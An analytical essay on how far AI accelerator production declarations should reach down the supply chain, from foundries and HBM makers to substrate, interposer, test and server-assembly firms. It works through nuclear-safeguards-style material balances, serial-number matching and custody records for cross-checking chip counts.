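# Substrate makers, test houses and server assemblers: how far AI chip production declarations should reach

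## From silicon wafer to server rack, and who would declare each step

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip that does the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples, and the largest models need thousands of accelerators working together. Because accelerators are expensive physical objects made in a small number of factories, several groups of researchers have proposed basing an international AI agreement on controlling them. Any such scheme includes a count of new chips, in which states would require their industries to report how many accelerators, or parts of accelerators, they make, and an international body would check the reports.

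Discussion of who should report usually begins with the core plants, which are the leading-edge fabs (fabrication plants) that make the processors, the plants that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging plants that join processors and memory into one unit. Outer-edge firms work alongside or after these plants, making interposers, package substrates and substrate materials, testing finished chips, or assembling circuit boards and servers. Whether they should report too depends on what each of them does to the chip.

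### One accelerator, step by step

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, goes through all of these steps. Nvidia designs and sells it but runs none of the factories.

The B200 begins at a fab belonging to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Over several months, the fab builds up transistors and wiring, layer by layer, on a blank silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. The finished wafer holds some sixty processor dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Each B200 needs two good dies. Probe needles test the dies before they are cut apart, so the number of good ones is known at that stage.

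The memory comes from another industry. A memory maker such as SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron produces wafers of memory chips, thins them, and stacks eight or more chips on a base die, with vertical wires running through the silicon. The resulting HBM stack is about the size of a fingernail, and eight of them surround the two processor dies in a B200.

The processor and memory exchange data over thousands of connections that are too fine for an ordinary circuit board. These connections run through the interposer, a thin layer under all the dies in the package. Many earlier accelerators used a plain piece of silicon for this layer, while the B200 uses organic material with small silicon bridges embedded in it. TSMC makes most of its own interposers, but a packaging company without an interposer production line can buy them from a foundry.

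TSMC calls its advanced packaging CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of the work. Machines place the processor dies and memory stacks on interposers that are still part of a wafer, fill the gaps with resin, cut the wafer into units and mount each unit on its own package substrate. TSMC passes some of the last stage to outside companies known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). Ten pieces of expensive silicon become one accelerator, so from here on a single number describes it.

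The package substrate comes from a specialist such as Ibiden in Japan or Unimicron in Taiwan. It is a small multilayer board with very fine contacts on top and coarser ones underneath, made by laminating copper and an insulating film onto a stiff core. For high-end chips, the film is Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF) and the core contains glass cloth. The firms that supply the film and cloth are one step further up the supply chain and never handle a chip.

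An OSAT or an independent test house then runs final test to check whether each finished package works. A machine presses the package into a socket, operates it at set temperatures and voltages, and either grades it by what it can do or rejects it.

After that the work looks more like ordinary electronics assembly. In Nvidia's GB200 systems, a contract manufacturer solders two Blackwell GPUs and one Nvidia CPU onto a circuit board. The boards then go to an original design manufacturer (ODM), a firm such as Quanta or Wistron that builds servers sold under other companies' names. The ODM puts two boards into a flat chassis with cooling plates and network cards to make a compute tray, which the industry calls assembly level 10 (L10). At L11, the same ODM or another one installs eighteen compute trays in a cabinet with switches, power supplies and coolant pipes, producing a rack of 72 GPUs ready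 for a data center.

One such rack gives an idea of what each firm would have to count:

| Step | Kind of firm | What leaves the site | Number behind one 72-GPU rack | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic die | Foundry | Tested processor dies | 144 | Core |
| HBM | Memory maker | Memory stacks | 576 | Core |
| Interposer | Foundry or packaging company | Interposers | 72 | Outer edge |
| Package substrate | Substrate maker | Small multilayer boards | 72 | Outer edge |
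| Advanced packaging | Foundry, with some OSATs | Untested accelerators | 72 | Core |
| Final test | OSAT or test house | Graded accelerators | 72 | Outer edge |
| Circuit board | Contract manufacturer | Boards with two GPUs each | 36 | Outer edge |
| Compute tray (L10) | ODM | Trays with four GPUs each | 18 | Outer edge |
| Rack (L11) | ODM | Complete racks | 1 | Outer edge |

The figures assume no scrap and leave out the dies and substrates in the rack's CPUs and network switches. The last column also simplifies the industry. Where TSMC makes an interposer and uses it in-house, a core plant already has the interposer count, and an OSAT that finishes packages may also test them.

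### What a production declaration is for

A declaration, here, is a formal report of what a site makes, holds or ships, submitted to an agreement's verifying body. A packaging plant, for instance, might report each quarter how many accelerators of each model it finished, how many it scrapped, how many it had in stock and where it sent the rest. The declarant is the firm or site that has to supply the report. It would probably report to its own government, which would forward the figures to the verifying body.

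Production declarations are meant to ensure that every new AI chip enters a known inventory. The most detailed example of such an inventory is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which includes a complete draft agreement with commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI systems much more capable than people. Under Article V of the draft, each state would give a Coalition Technical Body a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list locations, quantities and serial numbers where they exist. Anyone moving AI chips would need approval and have to give 14 days' notice.

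The register covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, a model from 2022. A B200 does roughly two and a half times the arithmetic of an H100, so eight of them, which fill only two compute trays, would exceed that threshold. An inventory meant to work at that scale has to track nearly every tray from the factory to the data center.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make the clearest case for counting chips at the factory rather than relying on inspectors to find data centers. Their paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, *How to Catch a GPU*, divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, getting new chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips in hidden ones. The third is the hardest. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier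 AI chips to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Even after further tracing, Koopmanschap and Barten expect something like a million chips to stay unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably find a facility that draws more than about 10 megawatts, equivalent to around 10,000 H100s, but below that the external signs fade quickly.

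If all new chips go straight into the inventory, the hidden stock can't grow, and the search for it happens only once, when the agreement starts. That stock should also matter less over time, since AI chips are useful for only a few years. This seems to me the strongest reason to have production declarations.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "This arithmetic of stocks and flows is the strongest reason to have production declarations at all."]

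A declaration proves little by itself, because a state that wants a secret stock can report a lower number. It becomes useful when someone else's count should match it, and substrate makers, test houses and server assemblers could provide such counts.

Deciding who declares is harder for TSMC's most important plants because they are in Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state and which could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar to the way Taiwan handles nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

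### What the published proposals cover

Article VI of the MIRI draft aims to have the Technical Body track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster, and to prevent an unmonitored supply chain from forming. Production would have to stop at any facility where tracking is not feasible or not yet in place. The agreement's Executive Council, which the United States and China would lead, could also limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year, which would require a reliable count of total production.

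The article's list of activities to monitor runs from the fabrication of HBM and logic chips to testing, packaging and assembly. Chip companies often use "assembly" for putting a die into its package, but the commentary makes clear that here it means server assembly. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with HBM, logic dies and the steps that follow. They give packaging, testing and server assembly as examples, along with key inputs such as the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip layers. The same list appears in a version of the commentary on the website If Anyone Builds It.

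The draft covers test houses and server builders as well as the core plants. Neither the article nor its commentary mentions package substrates or interposers. The article could still cover them, because it includes "key inputs" and "relevant hardware" and leaves the definitions to an annex that has not been written. Scher and colleagues give no reason for the omission. They may not have considered substrates, or may have thought them too ordinary to matter.

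Their case for feasibility is that the supply chain is narrow. A few companies make the memory, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced logic, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. They concede that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. They also point out that IAEA safeguards already track components and precursors through a long supply chain. That is decent evidence that an inspectorate can do such work, but it doesn't show which chip components are worth tracking.

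Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, by the policies each one includes. Six include some form of chip production tracking, three include inspections of chip fabs, and only two would cap production. One of the three with inspections, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), has no production tracking as such, but under it inspectors would visit semiconductor plants to determine how many chips they make. The comparison is coarse for present purposes because Koopmanschap and Barten put all variants of a policy into one category, so "chip production tracking" could mean a report from one fab or a chain of reports down to the rack.

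They judge that tracking each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation is technically sufficient, because the supply chain is so concentrated. However, their evidence for concentration covers TSMC's fabs and packaging lines, the three HBM makers and ASML, but not test houses or server assembly, although a chip has to pass through both on its way to a data center. They assess only technical feasibility, and warn that legal and commercial obstacles, or objections from sovereign states, may limit tracking sooner.

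### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, no international agreement that obliges states to declare chip production appears to be in force. China and the United States, the two governments that matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but about other aspects of it. Their officials held a first dialogue in September, within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue it as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel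 for communicating about incidents.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agenda he described did not include chip output. The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

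The US and China are still opponents on chips themselves. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open when the two presidents met in Shenzhen three days later (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

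The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent disclosed it in a television interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding falls far short of a regime of factory reports and inspectors. Trump has also said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reported that prominent Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected American executives' calls for a slowdown, although one of them, Gong Ke, favoured safety standards and compulsory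 incident reports modelled on civil aviation.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and they wrote the draft so that governments would have something ready if it appeared. They left the list of declarants, among other things, for an annex. Almost any version of the list would include logic fabs, HBM plants and advanced packaging plants. The drafters would have to decide which other steps in the chain, from weaving glass cloth to building racks, reveal enough to justify a duty to declare.

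## How one company's count checks another's

The main reason to add a declarant is to cross-check two declarations that should agree because they count the same chips or parts. If a substrate maker reports delivering 100,000 substrates to a plant and the plant reports receiving 80,000, at least one of them is mistaken or lying, and the verifying body can ask both firms about the other 20,000.

Cross-checks come in three kinds. A material balance compares the total number of parts that entered a plant with the total number of chips that left it. A serial-number match compares two lists unit by unit. A chain-of-custody check compares the records that sender and receiver each make whenever goods change hands. The material balance needs the least data from the firms but is the least precise.

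### Parts in, chips out

The material balance is an old tool of nuclear safeguards. The IAEA (2022), which checks that states do not divert civilian uranium and plutonium to weapons, describes the routine in its *Safeguards Glossary* under the name nuclear material accountancy. The operator of a nuclear site divides it into areas, each with a boundary at which staff can measure whatever goes in or out. They record every transfer. At intervals they also take a physical inventory, in which they measure what is really on hand. For the period between two inventories the calculation is:

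*MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE*

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for".

The equation carries over to a packaging plant and its package substrates if every accelerator uses a known number of them. One each will do for now; the real ratios for substrates and interposers come in the next section. A substrate leaves the plant either inside a finished chip or as scrap, and PE minus PB is the change in stock, so:

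*unexplained difference = parts delivered − parts in finished chips − parts scrapped − change in stock*

Only the packaging plant knows the last three figures, so it has to supply them, but the delivery figure should come from the substrate maker. If the plant supplied all four, it could lower the delivery figure by however many chips it wanted to hide, and the balance would still come out at zero. An outside delivery figure is the main thing a substrate maker would contribute as a declarant.

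In an example with invented numbers, a substrate maker declares that it delivered 1,120,000 substrates to a packaging plant in one quarter. The plant declares 1,000,000 finished accelerators, 50,000 scrapped substrates and 40,000 substrates added to its stock.

*1,120,000 − 1,000,000 − 50,000 − 40,000 = 30,000*

If the 30,000 unexplained substrates went into undeclared accelerators, those accelerators would fill more than 400 racks of 72 GPUs. The gap could also have an ordinary cause, such as a shipment in transit when the quarter ended or a bin of ruined substrates logged twice.

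### How many chips can go missing unnoticed

To tell a suspicious gap from an ordinary one, inspectors need to estimate how large the errors in the figures usually are. The common measure is the standard error, the typical size of the error in a calculated number. Counts of deliveries and finished chips should be fairly reliable, because firms send invoices for them. Scrap and stock are harder to count, because a substrate can fail on arrival or after the plant has mounted dies on it, and at any moment many substrates are in half-finished work.

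Suppose the plant's scrap figure has a standard error of 16,000 and its stock figure one of 12,000, again invented numbers. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

*√(16,000² + 12,000²) = 20,000*

The IAEA treats the balance as a statistical test. It assumes that nothing is missing and rejects that assumption only if the difference falls outside a limit, typically two or three standard errors either side of zero. Here the difference of 30,000 is one and a half standard errors, so it triggers no alarm under either limit. To trigger an alarm at three standard errors, the difference would have to exceed 60,000.

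A lower limit would catch more cheating but also flag more honest plants. If errors are normally distributed, an honest plant's balance will fall outside two standard errors about 4.6 percent of the time and outside three about 0.3 percent. An inspectorate that closed 40 balances a year would get roughly two false alarms a year at two standard errors and one a decade at three. In an agreement between rival governments, each false alarm would be diplomatically awkward, which is an argument for setting the limit at three.

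The test catches a shortfall equal to the limit of 60,000 substrates only half the time, because random error pushes the calculated gap below the limit as often as above it. The table gives the chance that a shortfall sets off an alarm in the invented plant, where the standard error is 20,000.

| Substrates really missing | Alarm at 40,000 (two standard errors) | Alarm at 60,000 (three standard errors) |
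|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 31% | 7% |
| 60,000 | 84% | 50% |
| 90,000 | over 99% | 93% |

A plant that diverts 30,000 chips in a single quarter would probably go undetected. Doing it every quarter is riskier if inspectors also add up the differences over successive quarters, as the IAEA does. After four quarters the invented plant would be 120,000 substrates short. If its errors were independent from one quarter to the next, the standard error of the total would only double, to 40,000, and the shortfall would reach the three-standard-error limit. By then 120,000 accelerators would have been diverted. If the plant's scrap and stock figures were wrong in the same direction every time, the standard error would quadruple instead, and the running total would be no better at revealing the diversion than a single quarter's difference.

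The most effective improvement would be to reduce the largest error, which is in the scrap figure. Halving it would lower the alarm limit from 60,000 to about 43,000, while halving the error in the stock figure would lower it only to about 51,000. Inspectors could reduce the stock error by counting what is on the shelves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI survey of verification methods, propose inspecting chip plants through inventory audits, cameras and interviews with employees. They rate such inspections as highly feasible and possible within a year, but their ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the 11 September attacks, and they have low confidence in most of them.

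Nuclear experience suggests that scrap will be the hard part to account for. The IAEA's published figures for the uncertainty it expects in balancing material accounts are 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, but 4 percent for separate scrap stores and 25 percent for waste stores. The invented packaging plant's figure, about 1.8 percent of deliveries, is somewhat worse than a reprocessing plant's.

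A real packaging plant ought to do better, because substrates are separate objects. The IAEA distinguishes plants that handle material in bulk, such as powder or solution, from those where it stays in discrete items, such as the fuel assemblies in a reactor. In bulk plants, some difference between the records and the physical count is normal. Where the material is in items, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation, even if the cause turns out to be a bookkeeping mistake. A packaging plant can physically count every substrate. The error in its balance depends mostly on how carefully it handles rejects, so an agreement could lower the detection limit by requiring better scrap records.

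### Hiding chips in the scrap

The example so far assumes that the plant reports its figures honestly but imprecisely. A plant that means to cheat can do something easier than hope to stay under the limit: declare 80,000 scrapped substrates instead of 50,000, which reduces the unexplained difference to zero. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners", meaning discards, losses or transfers to waste that an operator can adjust until the balance closes if nobody verifies them. Statistical tests on the totals cannot detect this.

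Looking at the scrap will. For a group of N items, of which D are missing or fake, the IAEA estimates the number of random checks needed as:

*n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))*

β is the chance that inspectors are willing to accept of missing the fraud altogether. In the example, N is 80,000 claimed scrap substrates and D is the 30,000 that do not exist. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of them, the formula gives seven checks. Large lies about scrap are easy to catch, provided that the pieces are still there to inspect and the plant has a list from which inspectors can choose. If it sends its rejects straight to a recycler, the figure is only its word. An agreement that relies on material balances would need a rule that plants keep scrapped substrates until an inspector has sampled them.

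### Which way a gap points

A positive difference means that more parts went into the plant than it can account for. Undeclared chips would produce this surplus, but so would theft, bad records or an exaggerated delivery figure. A surplus is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself prove that the plant made undeclared chips.

Suppose instead that the substrate maker had declared only 1,060,000 deliveries. The difference would be minus 30,000, so the plant would appear to have used more substrates than it was declared to have received. It may have run down undeclared stock or claimed chips that it did not make. A more worrying possibility is that it bought from a second, undeclared supplier, which could also be supplying an undeclared packaging plant. The parts balance cannot detect deliveries between a supplier and a plant that are both unknown to the verifying body, because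 it includes neither company's figures.

A count of parts also can't show where finished chips went. The invented plant could declare every accelerator honestly, account for every substrate, and still send 100,000 accelerators to a secret data center. The Epoch AI estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use has the same gap, since it gives a world total but leaves some chips without a known owner. Following the chips requires counts from firms further along the chain, which build finished accelerators into larger products. The same formula works for a server assembler: accelerators delivered, minus those in finished trays, minus rejects, minus the change in stock.

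Counts from substrate and interposer makers can help check whether a plant made more chips than it declared, while counts from server assemblers can help check whether the declared chips reached a declared place. Test houses come between them in the supply chain and could help with both.

### Matching serial numbers

If every substrate carries a unique number, the firms can submit lists instead of totals. In the invented example, the substrate maker submits 1,120,000 numbers. The packaging plant submits the numbers of the 1,000,000 substrates in its finished accelerators, the 50,000 it scrapped and the 40,000 it added to stock. A computer removes every number that appears on both lists, leaving 30,000 specific numbers.

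The gap is the same size as before, but it no longer has a standard error because nothing in it is estimated. The balance left inspectors with a difference too small to act on, whereas the match gives them 30,000 identified parts that they can ask the plant to produce or explain one by one. If any of those parts' numbers later turns up inside an accelerator, in any country, it is strong evidence that someone built undeclared chips. Padding the scrap figure also gets harder, because the plant has to declare which substrates it scrapped and inspectors can ask to see any of them. In principle, inspectors could then detect the diversion of a single chip, but the practical limit depends on how often honest firms misread or mistype numbers, and the records of existing treaties (in "What each added declarant costs") suggest that this happens a good deal.

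Matching can also use the accelerators' identifiers, described in the section on final test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI chips through their hardware, describes a registry that would track each chip by a unique identifier from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to nuclear material accountancy. The comparison fits nuclear plants that count fuel assemblies much better than those that weigh powder, because the registry would also track individual items.

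Inspectors can check the registry by sampling. If it lists 1,000,000 accelerators as installed in declared data centers and 1,000 of them are somewhere else, the IAEA formula gives about 2,300 random checks for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the misplaced chips. That is a lot of work, but far less than counting a million chips, and it would expose a diversion one-sixtieth the size of the 60,000 needed to trigger an alarm in the substrate balance.

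Inspectors can only do this if they know what should be there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) makes this point about the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that administers export controls. BIS has figures from licence applications and export filings, but these show what exporters have shipped over time, not what a site holds now. BIS requires inventory logs only from a class of approved foreign data centers, which also report twice a year. Its general record-keeping rules do not cover such logs. An international body that started from sales figures would have the same problem.

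Serial numbers can also be faked. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic ones will not stand up to an adversary, and they would prefer an identity that is physically part of the chip or that rests on a secret key stored inside it. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American smuggling indictment which alleges that the accused showed inspectors dummy servers with genuine-looking labels in place of machines that had already gone to China. They advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs and to examine the labels for tampering. A code printed on a substrate is even weaker proof of identity, because anyone can copy it onto another piece. It is useful only if the substrate maker keeps an honest list and someone looks at the actual parts from time to time.

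### Following each handover

Matching two firms' lists shows that a part left one and reached the other, but not necessarily who held it in between or for how long. Chain-of-custody records would show this, and Scher and Thiergart propose them for the whole chip supply chain, with each firm documenting the transfer and storage of components. For a batch of finished accelerators, the packaging plant would record when it released them and to which carrier, the carrier would record the pickup and delivery, and the test house would record when they arrived and how many there were.

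The IAEA does something similar for nuclear material, called transit matching. It pairs each shipment that one site or state reports with the receipt that another reports. Twice a year it sends member states the results and asks for any missing information. It also tracks the shipper/receiver difference, which is the gap between the amount the sender stated and the amount the receiver measured. The comparison is simpler for chips, since both sides only have to count boxes and their contents.

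Custody records are most useful against theft in transit. Koopmanschap and Barten note that obtaining chips during transport becomes easier as the number needed for a violation falls, and a few missing pallets would not show up in a quarterly balance. The records also give investigators a place to start, because a break in them points to a particular truck or warehouse, while a balance shows only that, for example, 30,000 parts went missing during the quarter.

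Avellar and Grunewald describe a check on exported chips in which an auditor picks a random sample and traces it through the documents, comparing the licence and the invoice with the air waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report. They give this check the lowest effectiveness rating on their scale and on-site inspection the highest. Firms can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures, and a chip may pass through several small resellers in different countries before anyone installs it. Avellar and Grunewald think that paper tracing alone would catch only actors of low to moderate sophistication.

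That verdict should apply less strongly inside the factory chain, where a substrate maker supplies a limited number of packaging plants month after month. The resellers who make exports so hard to follow come in only later. But the people who might want to cheat still write the records, so custody documents need occasional physical counts just as much as a material balance does.

### When two declarations are really one

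Every cross-check rests on the idea that a cheat would have trouble making both sides agree. This depends on who the two sides are.

A corporate group can defeat a cross-check without anyone outside noticing. TSMC, for example, makes most of its own interposers. If its interposer line and its packaging line both declare, the figures may come from the same database, and a manager who could falsify one could falsify the other. A second figure from inside the company would still catch clerical errors, but it adds little protection against deliberate concealment. The same is true of a figure from a supplier that the plant's owner controls through a holding company.

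Shared order data can have the same effect even among firms with no common owner. A chip designer might order substrates from one company and packaging from another, and send both its production plan. If each firm fills in its declaration from that plan, the two numbers will match even though neither firm has counted anything. The IAEA's nuclear reporting format partly addresses this problem with a code that shows whether a site measured the material itself or took the figure from another site's measurement or label. Chip declarations could require a similar code, so that inspectors know whether a receiving dock scanned the parts or a clerk copied the delivery note. Inspectors could then stop counting matches between copied figures as evidence.

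State control is much harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart assume that the adversary in an AI agreement is a government willing to spend billions of dollars to evade it. Such a government could instruct a substrate maker and a packaging plant on its territory to leave the same 30,000 units out of their reports, and their counts would still match. China is the obvious case, but any state with several production steps on its territory could try this.

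Invented numbers can again show how much a match should reduce suspicion. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that a plant is hiding chips. Two honest firms produce matching declarations 95 percent of the time. If the plant is cheating and its supplier is an uninvolved foreign company, their declarations match only 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a match lowers the inspectors' suspicion from 10 percent to a little over 1 percent. If one government writes both declarations, a cheating plant will match as often as an honest one, 95 percent of the time, so a match gives the inspectors no new information and their suspicion stays at 10 percent.

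Cross-checks between countries are therefore much more useful than those within one. A Japanese substrate maker that delivers to a plant in Taiwan answers to a different government from its customer, and neither government can secretly change the other's figures. Commercial interests also help, because buyers do not want to pay for parts that never arrived. Chain-of-custody records can bring in the carrier, which usually belongs to neither side. Sales records could serve some of the same purpose if the verifying body received them from both buyers and sellers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chip manufacturers, fabs and semiconductor suppliers all report their production volumes and sales to a global registry, subject to regular and surprise audits.

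When all the declaring companies are in one state, the verifying body has to produce the independent count itself. IAEA inspectors do this by measuring a random sample of items, calculating their own figure for unaccounted material, and comparing it with the operator's. For chips, inspectors could count substrates as they arrive at the packaging plant, or leave a tamper-resistant counter on the line. Adding another domestic declarant may still help, because a state has to keep more people quiet to falsify four firms' books than to falsify two. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective in checking claims about chip production. How much these help would depend on how safely employees in that state could talk to inspectors.

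## Interposers and package substrates: parts used once per chip

The invented packaging plant used exactly one package substrate for every accelerator, and real plants come close to that. *Trends and Infrastructure for AI* (Vardaman, 2025), a survey by the packaging consultancy TechSearch, lists how manufacturers build seven large packages, including Nvidia's A100, H200 and Blackwell and AMD's MI300. Each sits on a single substrate, and most also have a single interposer. A plant therefore uses one substrate, and usually one interposer, per working accelerator, plus any it ruins during production.

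Manufacturers also make each of these parts for one chip design. Mochizuki and Furukawa report in *Nvidia supplier Ibiden weighs faster expansion to meet AI demand, says CEO* that Ibiden's customers consult it early in product development because a substrate has to suit its chip. The H200's substrate measures 58 by 55 millimetres and Blackwell's 70 by 76, so a plant can't use spare H200 substrates for Blackwell. If a maker reported its shipments by part number, the report would show roughly how many packages of each design its customers could build. The report wouldn't show how fast those packages are, because chip companies often sell faster and slower versions of the same package.

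### Interposers come from older production lines

To make a silicon interposer, a fab etches deep holes into a blank wafer and fills them with copper, forming vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It then adds layers of copper wiring on top and grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the vias. The simplest interposers contain no transistors. According to *Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration* (van Eisden, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), the chip company Xilinx introduced them in 2011 to join the pieces of a large programmable chip that it could not make reliably in one piece. AMD later used them to place HBM beside a GPU.

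An interposer's wiring is much coarser than the finest layers of a modern processor, so a fab can make interposers on equipment several generations old. An agreement under which only leading-edge fabs report would miss the independent interposer makers.

The best-known of them is UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that does not compete with TSMC in leading-edge logic. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Establishes Non-TSMC CoWoS Supply Chain, UMC Doubles Interposer Capacity* (2023) relayed a newspaper report that UMC planned to increase its capacity from 3,000 interposer wafers a month to 10,000, as part of an Nvidia supply chain outside TSMC. A year later it was about 6,000 a month, according to the newsletter SEMIVISION, citing UMC's third-quarter 2024 earnings call. Samsung also has a foundry business and can make interposers for the chips it packages itself.

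The large OSATs have usually worked with interposers from a foundry, but this is changing. SPIL, a Taiwanese OSAT in the ASE group, is adding production lines with Nvidia's money, including lines for interposer wafer fabrication, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026). The new capacity should be ready by mid-2029. The American OSAT Amkor aims to raise its "interposer wafer capacity" in South Korea by more than 300 percent by the end of 2028, according to NVIDIA's announcement of October 2026. That phrase could mean that Amkor will make interposers, or only that it will mount chips on more of them, since the industry measures both in wafers.

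An interposer bought from UMC comes with an independent count that can be used for cross-checking, but one that TSMC makes for itself does not. SPIL's new lines would turn some independent counts into internal ones.

### From wafers to accelerators

Interposer makers usually state their output in wafers. To convert that output into a number of AI chips for an inventory, inspectors need to know how many interposers fit on a wafer.

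A first estimate divides the wafer's area by the interposer's. A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, and Vardaman gives the MI300's interposer as roughly 60 by 50 millimetres, or 3,000 square millimetres. That would make 23 interposers, but rectangles don't fill a circle, and large ones waste a lot of its edge. Chip engineers often correct for this with a shortcut:

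*N = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)*

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one piece. The formula gives 11 for the MI300, which is too low because the formula works well only for pieces much smaller than the wafer.

Laying out the rectangles is more reliable. If the outermost 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable, the usable circle has a radius of 147 millimetres. Three rows of four MI300 interposers fit across the middle, with a row of two above and another below, making 16. The farthest corner is then about 141 millimetres from the centre. The table repeats this for a smaller package and a larger one, ignoring the thin saw lines between pieces. It treats the A100 and Rubin Ultra interposers as square, because Vardaman gives only their areas. Rubin Ultra is a future Nvidia design, and its figures are projections made in 2025.

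| Package | Interposer area | Interposers per wafer | Wafer area used | Output of 6,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | about 1,600 mm² | 32 | 72% | 192,000 |
| AMD MI300 | about 3,000 mm² | 16 | 68% | 96,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | about 4,700 mm² | 9 | 60% | 54,000 |

The last column assumes UMC's reported capacity of 6,000 wafers a month and no defects. Those wafers could serve 54,000 accelerators or 192,000, depending on the design. Declaring only wafers would therefore leave a lot of room for cheating, so interposer makers would have to report good interposers by part number.

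Wafer figures are still useful as a rough outside check. Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators of each type were produced, calculates the CoWoS capacity they needed, and compares it with estimates of total supply based on reported wafers per month. An inspectorate could do the same with declared accelerators. Published capacity figures are too imprecise to reveal a few thousand missing chips, but they could show that a plant had capacity for far more than it declared.

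The conversion will change again as packages grow. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) notes that round wafers now limit package size and the share of each wafer that manufacturers can use. Some companies want to move to rectangular panels, which would waste less material and hold a different number of interposers.

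### Small bridges instead of a full interposer

A large piece of silicon is expensive, and only the small strip between neighbouring dies needs the finest wiring. Two families of designs therefore put silicon only in that strip.

TSMC's version, CoWoS-L, gives the B200 its organic interposer with embedded bridges. Each accelerator still has one interposer, but the packaging company builds the organic layer itself, and an outside fab could supply at most the bridges. A related version, CoWoS-R, has the organic layer without bridges, and Amazon uses it for its Trainium2 accelerator. A treaty that defined an interposer as a piece of silicon would miss both, so it would be better to define it by function, as the layer that wires dies to each other above the package substrate.

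Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) uses bridges inside the substrate instead of an interposer. The substrate maker embeds them during its own production, and the packaging plant mounts the processor dies and memory directly on top. UMC makes the bridges on mature lines in Taiwan and Singapore, according to TrendForce's *PSMC Reportedly Becomes Intel's Exclusive EMIB Silicon Capacitor Supplier* (2026), and Intel expects to deploy a newer version, EMIB-T, in high volume in 2027.

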